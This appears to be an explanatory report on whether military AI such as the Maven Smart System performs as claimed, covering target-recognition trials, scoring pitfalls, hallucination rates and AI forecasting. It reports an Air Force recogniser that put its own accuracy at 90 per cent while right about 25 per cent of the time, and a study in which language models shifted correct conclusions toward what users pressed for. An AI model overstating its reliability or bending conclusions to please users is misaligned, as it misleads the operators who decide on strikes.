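# Can military AI do what it is advertised to do? Capability, predictability and testing before fielding

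## What is claimed for military AI, and what trust in it means

Military artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from software that forecasts when a truck will need repair to weapons that choose their own targets. Decision-support systems, which give people information or recommendations but leave the decision to them, fall between the two. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues recount in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Programmers built the early ones from hand-written decision trees. The newer ones learn patterns from data, which lets them pick out a tank in drone video or draft a briefing, but also makes their behaviour hard to predict when new data look unlike anything they learned from.

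Most of the public evidence on how well these systems work is American, but other armed forces use them too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza, and that Ukraine pools battlefield sensor data in Delta, GisArta and Kropyva. Officials and vendors want such software to help with jobs including identifying targets, analysing intelligence and developing courses of action.

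### Three tasks

Identifying a target means finding an object in sensor data and deciding what it is. In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, with most of their surveillance trained on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that image-recognition software picked out a vehicle that human watchers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but whether that vehicle was a target is still disputed.

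Intelligence analysis means turning many reports and images into a judgement about what is happening or what an enemy intends. MetaConstellation, a product of the US data company Palantir, takes in satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Vision models track vehicles and buildings, language software searches text for hostile actors and their intentions, and analysts can query all of this material in plain English. This description comes largely from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues remark that journalists often seem to repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

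In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action (candidate plans for which forces do what, where and when), and sets parts of one in motion from the same screen. The scenario was invented and the capabilities were still planned, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026).

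### How the Maven Smart System works

The best-documented system that is involved in all three tasks is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every US combatant command now uses the system, as do NATO allies.

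The process starts with data feeds. According to CSIS, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, connected 179 sources to its version of Maven in 2024. The data that matter for targeting include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Maven puts them on one map, whereas analysts previously moved between disconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) followed the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps as it developed the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She found that without the software, the Army staffs who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite data.

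Computer-vision models then search the images for objects of interest and mark each potential target with a yellow box. An analyst reviews each label and confirms or rejects it.

Language-model tools work on top of this through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects Maven to a large language model. One tool analyses documents that a user uploads, another gives assistants access to an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. An analyst can check a box around a truck against the image beneath it, but cannot check a paragraph about intent that way. The underlying model can also change. Anthropic's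 Claude filled the role until a contract dispute in 2026, when the Pentagon moved to have its vendors remove it and Anthropic went to court.

Next, a user turns a detection into a proposed target. In a demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, the Pentagon's AI chief does this with a few mouse clicks, and the target moves to a step labelled "course of action". In this step, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, which is a much narrower task than planning a battle.

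The human decision comes last. In the exercises Probasco studied, the request to strike went through the chain of command for approval. A person orders the strike, watches its effects through the same sensors and stores the damage assessment. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. The work involved in that decision can vary, though. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, written for the defence publisher Janes, that parts of the system can run automatically from sensor to weapon once an operator has approved a target. The person who approves it judges information that the earlier steps have filtered, labelled and ranked.

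### Faster, more, fewer, better

At an event in September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, and promoted AI as a way to make better decisions faster (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These remarks contain separate claims that the work goes faster, that more of it gets done, and that it gets done better. Officials often add that it takes fewer people. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

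Speed is the benefit with the most testimony behind it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Cooper as saying that AI tools can reduce processes that take hours or even days to seconds. An unnamed official in Manson's book says that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. But much of the gain may have little to do with how well a model recognises anything. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If those figures are taken literally, software that only eliminated the gathering would make the whole job about 33 times faster (1 ÷ 0.03). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief also said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Replacing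 that many systems is a real achievement, mostly in data integration.

People also change what a figure measures when they repeat it. Probasco reports that in the exercises about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff behind it. Kahn and colleagues, citing her study, write that the corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. They seem to have turned the ratio of the two staffs into a ratio of speeds. Probasco also writes that Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Maven can already nominate 1,000 targets an hour.

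The claim that Maven makes targeting more accurate matters most to the people in the vehicle, but it has the least public evidence. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement. It supports this by saying that people can check the labels, but gives no error rate. Shabibi's companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, though this does not prove that Maven made targeting worse.

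The gap matters more as output rises, because a force that becomes faster, leaner and more productive without becoming more accurate will make more mistakes. Suppose a staff approves 100 targets a day and 5 per cent are mistakes. If software lets the same staff approve 1,000 a day at the same error rate, the number of mistakes rises from five to 50. To keep it at five, the error rate would have to fall to 0.5 per cent.

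### Capability, predictability and trust

Capability is how well a system performs a stated task under stated conditions, usually compared with the people or tools it would replace. Predictability is how well its users can foresee what it will do, including when it will fail. Suppose two detectors each get 90 of 100 images right, but one makes its ten errors at random while the other makes all ten on images taken in snow. Their capability on that set is the same, but a unit that knows about the snow problem can give those images to a human analyst, which makes the second detector more useful. Something similar happened in Scarlet Dragon, where soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

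Trust is the decision to rely on a system because one expects it to perform as intended. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) uses nearly this definition in a survey experiment with US officers, partly because researchers can measure trust defined this way. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability in the conditions at hand. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) explains that people who trust a good tool too little leave it unused, while people who trust too much rely on a limited or untested one. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems lists calibrated trust among the things testers should examine during development.

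People can trust automated advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on a wrong recommendation or by failing to act because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice that is correct or better than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give an example of aversion from 1988, when the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and shot the aircraft down.

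All of this treats trust as an expectation of reliability. Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that this is not enough for some machines. Their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* distinguish thin trust, which a soldier has in a rifle because she knows what it will do, from thick trust, which she has in a comrade, even in a situation neither has trained for, because she knows his values, beliefs and dispositions. A truly autonomous weapon adapts to changing circumstances, so its behaviour in war will not be predictable enough for thin trust. Thick trust would require soldiers to understand why the weapon acts, which they cannot learn from the way armed forces buy equipment and train with it. Soldiers will therefore trust a weapon less the more autonomous it is. Roff and Danks suggest three possible remedies: a specialist handler, like the soldiers who work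 with animals; training the machine together with its whole unit; and a procurement process through which everyone comes to understand the system.

The difficult step is the idea that a machine has reasons that people could understand. The slides acknowledge that talk of beliefs and desires may not apply to machines. In an Increment interview, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks makes the more modest claim that it is very hard to know whether a system will do the right thing in a surprising situation without knowing what it prioritises. Developers could at least try to find that out and tell the user. British policy is broadly similar. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card produced with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, links the argument to the ministry's 2024 rules on AI, which call for qualified staff, explainable designs and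 monitoring throughout a system's life.

Roff and Danks wrote about weapons that engage targets without a human operator, and Maven is not one. Thin trust may well be enough for a system that detects vehicles. It seems less adequate for a language model that proposes plans, because each request is new and the answer depends on how the model weighs speed against considerations such as ammunition or civilian lives.

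### What an operator has to go on

Operators seldom learn from day to day which outputs were right, which makes it hard to calibrate their trust. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, notes that an operator can verify a machine's identification of an enemy vehicle in principle, though perhaps not at the moment of decision. Plans and forecasts may be impossible to check even afterwards, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a plan that rested on a spurious correlation may still succeed. Pfaff adds that it is easy to measure whether something is faster, but not whether it is better.

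Feedback is limited and uneven. Analysts may never discover an object that both they and the software missed, or recheck a detection they wrongly dismissed. After a strike, the attacker may be unable to reach the site, or may dispute what survivors report, as happened at Barisha.

So operators rely on substitutes. One is their own experience, which is vivid but covers few cases, mostly ordinary ones. Another is reputation. Lushenko describes trust by proxy, in which people trust an AI system because they have watched others use it. Maven's user base grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and a senior official told Harper's audience that everybody wants the system once they see its power, but this is evidence only of demand. The third is test results, which can cover conditions no single operator has met, if somebody competent and independent ran the tests.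 A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon lacks the capacity to verify for itself what its vendors deliver.

Researchers and auditors can supply some of what operators lack. Trials that give software and human staff the same task, and score the results against known answers or by expert judgment, measure capability under the conditions of the trial. Statistics show how often a system might still fail after passing a given number of tests, which bears on predictability. Records of testing before fielding (the release of a system to military units) show whether typical users tried it in realistic conditions, and for which conditions it was approved. Experiments on operators show whether their trust follows a system's reliability, but not whether a particular system deserves that trust. Wartime use offers real conditions and an enemy trying to deceive the sensors. It yields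 many figures on speed and output, but measuring accuracy requires someone to establish afterwards who was hit.

In April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office audited the Pentagon's effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all its forces. Maven is now a core component of that effort. According to CSIS's summary, the auditors found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the work and had not yet set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them.

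## Trials of target identification against human analysts

Target identification is the easiest of the three tasks to score, because a vehicle either is a missile launcher or is not. Testers collect images whose contents they already know, run a recogniser (software that finds and names objects in images) on them, and compare its detections with this ground truth.

### How testers score a recogniser

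Recall is the share of real targets that the recogniser finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. The false-alarm rate, as used here, is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags. Precision also depends on how rare the targets are, so a recogniser with high recall and a low false-alarm rate can still have low precision.

Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and an analyst uses recognition software with 90 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false-alarm rate. The software finds 90 launchers and wrongly flags 198 of the other 9,900 vehicles. The analyst therefore sees 288 detections, and the software's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is only 31 per cent. On a test set of 5,000 launchers and 5,000 other vehicles, the same software would make 4,500 true detections and 100 false ones, for a precision of 98 per cent.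 A vendor could truthfully report the 98 per cent test result to a unit even though the software's precision would be 31 per cent in the field.

"Accuracy" is even less informative. If it means the share of all vehicles that the software sorts correctly, the recogniser in the first example scores 98 per cent, while a program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent. Most published results for military recognisers include an accuracy figure without defining it.

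Test scores also depend on what counts as a correct answer. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) describes a test of publicly available models on new military imagery with small and partly hidden objects. The experimenters merged tanks, trucks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class. This suited their aim of testing whether models trained on civilian pictures work on military ones, but even a perfect score would not show that a model can tell a tank from a bus.

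With video, testers also have to decide whether to count frames or objects. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms assessed every frame separately, so their detections flickered on and off. A detector that catches a parked truck in 60 per cent of frames will almost certainly catch it at some point in a minute of video. It could score 60 per cent by frames and close to 100 per cent by trucks. (The analysts found the flicker so distracting that they soon stopped using the software.)

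Ground truth can also be wrong, since people usually label the images by hand. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. Manson told The Wire China that their work was inconsistent, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the imagery. If a trial compares software with analysts and analysts also supplied the labels, it partly measures whether the software agrees with analysts, and the software gets no credit for detecting something they missed.

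### Maven's first video trials

Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes an early field trial. In December 2017 the Maven team ran its algorithms on video from a ScanEagle, a small drone, at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. A few days into the trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time. Just over a week in, after six updates, its accuracy was about 80 per cent.

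The team had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and some unfamiliar animals. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said this was why the first five days of a deployment mattered so much for refining the algorithm. The improvement is good evidence that developers on site could adapt the software to one place quickly, but weaker evidence of general capability, because the team was tuning the software to the place where it measured the result. The article doesn't give a score for human analysts or the number of objects.

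Other accounts of the early deployments give lower figures. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the scholar Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, put the accuracy of early detections at around 50 per cent. They also report many false detections and difficulty telling men, women and children apart. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time. These figures need not contradict the 2017 figure of 80 per cent. Kraus's figure describes precision, while the 2017 figure may describe something else, such as how often the software correctly labelled a visible object.

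The software could still be useful despite its low precision. Special operators in Somalia disconnected it at first, but a Maven contractor persuaded them to try again. During a live raid, an algorithm then detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Soldiers may gladly check several false alarms for one detection like that. But this is a single success, and there is no count of the people the software missed on other raids.

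### Sixty per cent against eighty-four

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 per cent of the time. Maven's score was even lower outside the deserts that dominated its training data. The figures come from Bloomberg, for which Manson reported on the corps in 2023 and 2024. The summary does not state how many images the test used, whether the analysts and the software saw the same ones, how long the analysts had, or how many false alarms either side raised.

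On these figures, the machine was 24 percentage points worse than humans, although one member of the Maven team, talking to Manson about friendly fire, argued that "the machine can't be worse than a human". But Manson told The Wire China that the team had struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no human baseline. The 84 per cent figure for humans may therefore reflect one corps's experience more than a controlled trial.

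The team also objected, reasonably, that algorithms could search far more territory than people could. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Shultz and Clarke report that when a senior Pentagon official visited Baghdad in 2016 and asked who was analysing the video from small drones, the answer was nobody. Suppose 1,000 tanks are spread evenly over an area, and the analysts have time to look at a tenth of the images. At 84 per cent recall, they find 84 tanks. Software with 60 per cent recall that searches every image finds 600, although somebody then has to sort those from the false alarms.

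People may also do worse in the field than in a test, because they miss targets more often when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7 per cent to 30 per cent when the share of images with a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Launchers make up 1 per cent of the vehicles in the example above. If analysts missed 30 per cent of them, they would find 70, while the recogniser would find 90.

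One explanation is that searchers want more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare, which is called a criterion shift. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse such shifts across many experiments in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, and note that targets make up well under 1 per cent of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. A trial in which half the images contain a tank would therefore tend to overstate both the software's precision and the analysts' recall.

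### What happens when the scene changes

The 60 per cent and 84 per cent results are now out of date. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figures. The older record is more useful as evidence of what happened whenever the software was used somewhere new.

Manson reports that Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow, and they could not tell when a tank had lost its turret, so they were no use for assessing damage. The team gathered satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had its vendors retrain the models. Scores recovered, but this took time, and a force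 that relies on such software may need it most in the first days of a war.

To prepare better for a conflict over Taiwan, Maven's developers began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships. In 2025 they showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson reported in 2026 that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. On a drone boat with one camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, an interview for the Carnegie Endowment (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says attempts to put target recognition on the drones themselves have not succeeded so far, partly because the algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit to many different drones.

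The Maven team could see that its scores had fallen, but software that the US Air Force described in 2021 gave no such warning. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental target recogniser started with data from one sensor, which viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the software was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data but put its own accuracy at 90 per cent.

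Recognisers usually attach a confidence score to each detection, and users can choose to see only detections above some threshold. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 detections marked "90 per cent" will be right. On one reading of Simpson's account, only about 25 were right. Ignoring low-confidence detections would not have protected an operator, because the errors came with high confidence. The case is therefore at least as much about predictability as about capability.

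Simpson's account is a general's spoken summary of one test, with rounded figures and no sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it doesn't show which change made the software perform worse. Simpson blamed the training data, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. The engineer and former Navy pilot Missy Cummings, whose work the article cites, explains that this brittleness arises when training data contain too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. Military software is especially prone to it, because Russian and Chinese missiles are much harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians are.

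Research on radar images shows how a standard test can hide the same weakness. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes, by day or night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested systems that recognise targets in these images mainly on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. Deep networks now score about 99 per cent on its standard test. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) reports that the test uses only one individual vehicle of each type, with the radar looking down at 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images. A network is therefore tested on the same T-72 tank it was trained on, seen from two degrees lower.

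A network may be able to identify a tank from the background alone. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites work from 2004 and 2005 in which Schumacher and colleagues showed that several methods scored well by exploiting the ground around the vehicles, which looked alike in the training and test images. Experimenters can check for this by blanking out the vehicle and testing whether the network can still identify it. If the network still does much better than chance, part of its score does not come from recognising vehicles.

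*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) presents a harder test, with 194,324 radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Networks trained on its simple scenes have very low accuracy on its cluttered ones, which the paper tentatively attributes to the background. The comparison includes no human analysts, so it cannot show whether people would do better. But it gives a buyer who hears "99 per cent" reason to ask how far the test images differed from the training images.

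### Twenty people in Scarlet Dragon

The best-known result in Maven's favour is still that about 20 people in the Scarlet Dragon exercises matched the 2003 cell, which had a staff of more than 2,000. The exercises cover the whole process of finding targets, checking that they are lawful, assigning them to units and firing. They start with simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets. Probasco and her team interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one exercise to learn how the corps had developed the software. They chose not to publish details of an operational system.

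This result is about staffing and speed. Probasco does not define the "performance" that the two cells shared, but she writes that the general who championed the project judged it by the efficiency of targeting. A cell can process the wrong targets efficiently, and she gives no error rate for either cell, so the comparison does not show whether the 20 people misidentified one target in 100 or one in five.

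"100 times more productive" is a poor summary of the difference in staff. The figure of 20 covers the cell itself, whereas the figure of 2,000 covers the staff who supported its predecessor. Scarlet Dragon also brought in developers, technicians and testers, and at least 21 companies helped develop the system. Communications improved and the number of satellites grew in the 20 years between the two cells, among other changes. The 2003 cell also faced a real enemy. These differences don't rule out a real saving, and even a much smaller one would be impressive.

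The exercises could have measured accuracy. The people who set out the practice targets knew what and where they were, so the exercises had the ground truth that a battlefield lacks. The corps could have calculated the cell's recall and precision with and without the software.

### Software against analysts, or analysts with software

Testing software against analysts is useful to a commander who is considering replacing analysts with software. The Maven team instead intended the software to search and a person to check what it found. A test of that arrangement would compare analysts who have the software with analysts who do not, using the same images and time limit. None of the Maven figures above comes from such a trial.

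Medicine offers a model for these trials. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites a study by Chang and colleagues in which radiologists who used an AI detection system found 13.8 per cent more breast cancers than radiologists who did not. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs that number far more than the software's score alone, though it also needs to know how many healthy women the radiologists called back. Kahn and colleagues included a control group that received no advice in their aircraft-identification experiment for much the same reason.

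Separate scores for the software and the analyst are not enough to predict how well they will do together. In the launcher example, the software made 288 detections, of which 90 were real launchers. A careful analyst who keeps all 90 and rejects nine in ten of the false detections passes on about 110 targets, of which 82 per cent are right. A hurried analyst who accepts everything passes on all 288, of which 31 per cent are right. The hurried analyst is plausible, since an officer speaking to Manson described approving Maven's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Neither analyst will find the ten launchers the software missed if they look only at what it flags. But the software has raised the share of launchers among the vehicles they see from 1 per cent to 31 per cent, which may make them less likely to overlook one.

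The right comparison also depends on how much work is left for people. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers counted six points in their decision cycle that involved a human. With Maven, computers replaced people at three of these, and at another the human became a supervisor. The software's own error rate matters more as humans do less. A good trial would therefore score software alone, analysts alone and analysts with software, in terrain new to the software and with targets as rare as they are in the field. Where nobody would otherwise have watched the video, as in Baghdad in 2016, the software only has to find enough real targets to justify the time people spend checking false ones, even if it performs worse than an analyst.

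## Trials of intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysis is harder to score than target identification because it combines several tasks, and testers have known correct answers for only some of them. An analyst finds the reports that bear on a question, summarises them, judges which sources to believe, explains what is happening and forecasts what will happen next. Anyone who reads the whole file can check the first two tasks within hours or days by looking for relevant reports the analyst missed and errors in the summaries. Evidence showing whether a source should have been believed may arrive only months later. An explanation of an enemy's behaviour is correct if it matches the enemy's actual reasons, but the records of those reasons may stay in a closed archive for decades. A forecast can be scored once the date it names arrives.

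The best trials are nearly all civilian. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) covers intelligence analysis, but there it relies on ideas from Microsoft's Copilot rather than a trial. Asked what a language model could do, Copilot suggested finding patterns in large quantities of data and writing automated reports.

### Finding and summarising reports

In a civilian test called GDP.pdf, models answer professional questions from long documents. The 100 documents run to 4,592 pages, with the evidence scattered among text, tables, charts and footnotes. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for it. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests language models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with credit for 33.2 per cent of tasks. The firm's *Google continues to accelerate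 its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google's model reached 33.4 per cent in November, in line with the best scores measured.

A model can pass only a third of tasks and still meet most of the criteria. There are about 13 criteria per document. If a task has 13 and a model meets each of them 92 per cent of the time, independently, it will meet all 13 on only 34 per cent of tasks (0.92¹³). Which figure matters more depends on what the model leaves out. If a summary of a river crossing gets 12 points right but omits that the bridge can't carry tanks, the 12 correct points don't make up for the omission. GDP.pdf also gives the model the right document, so it doesn't show whether the model would have found that document among thousands.

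AI assistants have a poor record of summarising news. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, reports that the European Broadcasting Union found assistants misrepresenting news content in 45 per cent of the cases it evaluated. The assistants in that test are now at least a year old.

The nearest thing to an intelligence study concerns cyber threat reports, which describe who is attacking computer networks and how. Earlier papers tested language models on extracting facts from such reports and found high scores, including 89 per cent accuracy at identifying the traces an attack leaves behind. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) disputes this optimism, partly because the earlier work never measured predictability, in the sense of whether a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated. A high average score is of little use to an analyst if the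 model, given the same reports, names one group as the attacker on Monday and another on Tuesday.

### Invented facts

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. When it hasn't learned a fact well, it fills in something plausible, such as a date or the name of a regiment, and the sentence reads as smoothly as a correct one. Developers call this hallucination. Readers tend to trust precise detail because in human writing it usually means somebody looked something up. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, worry that articulate recommendations with exact coordinates and ranked targets will make operators too deferential.

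Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the combined number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, gets 79 of every 100 questions right. Its net score of 67 (right answers minus wrong ones) implies that it gets about 12 wrong and answers about nine partly or not at all. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57 per cent (12 ÷ 21), although it answers only about 12 per cent of all questions wrongly.

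Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for its sibling Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late-October figures of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, falling to 4 per cent at medium. If a vendor changed the model an analyst was using, the new one might guess ten times as often, and its prose would look no different. A low rate does not prove that a model is knowledgeable, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scores 8 per cent, and a model that declined every question would score zero.

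These questions test memory. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, explains that the models get no documents or search tools. The rate therefore can't predict how often a summary of supplied reports will contain an invention. It is more relevant when the reports leave a gap, for example when they name a missile but not its range and the model supplies a range from memory. A checklist of expected points can miss an addition like that. In a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis now compares everything the model writes with the source files, and gives no credit to work that contains a material invention, even if it meets every criterion.

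### Sources and explanations

There is hardly any evidence on how well AI models judge sources. HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite, comes closest, because some of its questions are about things that don't exist. Models invented answers to these up to 94 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but an enemy could exploit this weakness. If an enemy fakes radio traffic from a brigade that doesn't exist, an analyst who asks about the brigade needs to be told that there is no record of it. Rejecting a made-up name is still much easier than deciding whether to believe an informant who is usually right but has a reason to lie.

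Explanations can be tested where the tester knows the answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested whether 14 leading models could reach the correct conclusion from data and keep to it under pressure to conclude something else. The models that were most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most easily pressured into changing their conclusions. The study covered general, unclassified data analysis, but intelligence staffs will recognise the problem. Officers who already believe the enemy is bluffing tend to ask questions in a way that shows it. A force that chose its model by accuracy alone might get one that shifts its conclusions towards what its commanders already believe.

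### Forecasting

The evidence on forecasting is much better, largely because psychologists spent decades working out how to score people's forecasts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that respected geopolitical analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what "expert" could mean if they disagreed that much.

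The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an attack an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that anybody can forecast that the sun will rise, so a score means little unless it is compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions.

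AI forecasts are usually compared with those of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, a running comparison, while superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current news and combines the forecasts of several models. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from a database of armed conflicts, which makes it one of the few large tests to include military events.

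"Indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal skill. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the institute last collected human forecasts for the comparison in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Another series of tournaments avoids this problem by having humans and machines answer the same questions in the same months. Metaculus, a forecasting website, had ten professional forecasters answer 99 questions in early 2026 and combined their answers into one team forecast. It did the same for the ten best bots, which could not see the professionals' answers. On a scale where zero is a tie, the bots scored −1.25 (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer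 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, again not clearly different from a tie, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI also won the website's seasonal cup for the first time.

The best AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on public questions with clear answers. A language model without the searching and combining may be somewhat worse.

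### From public questions to secret ones

The tournaments don't test how well bots handle deliberate deception. A typical Metaculus question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and Tesla wasn't trying to mislead the bots. An enemy can move empty lorries around at night to mislead whoever is watching, and an enemy who knows that software reads every intercepted message has a reason to write messages to mislead the software.

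They also depend on a good supply of open information. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites earlier work in which single models forecast at close to chance when they could not look anything up. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of 527 forecasters had beaten that price after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system can therefore do well on these questions by staying near the price, but intelligence analysts have no market price for questions such as where an enemy has hidden its reserves.

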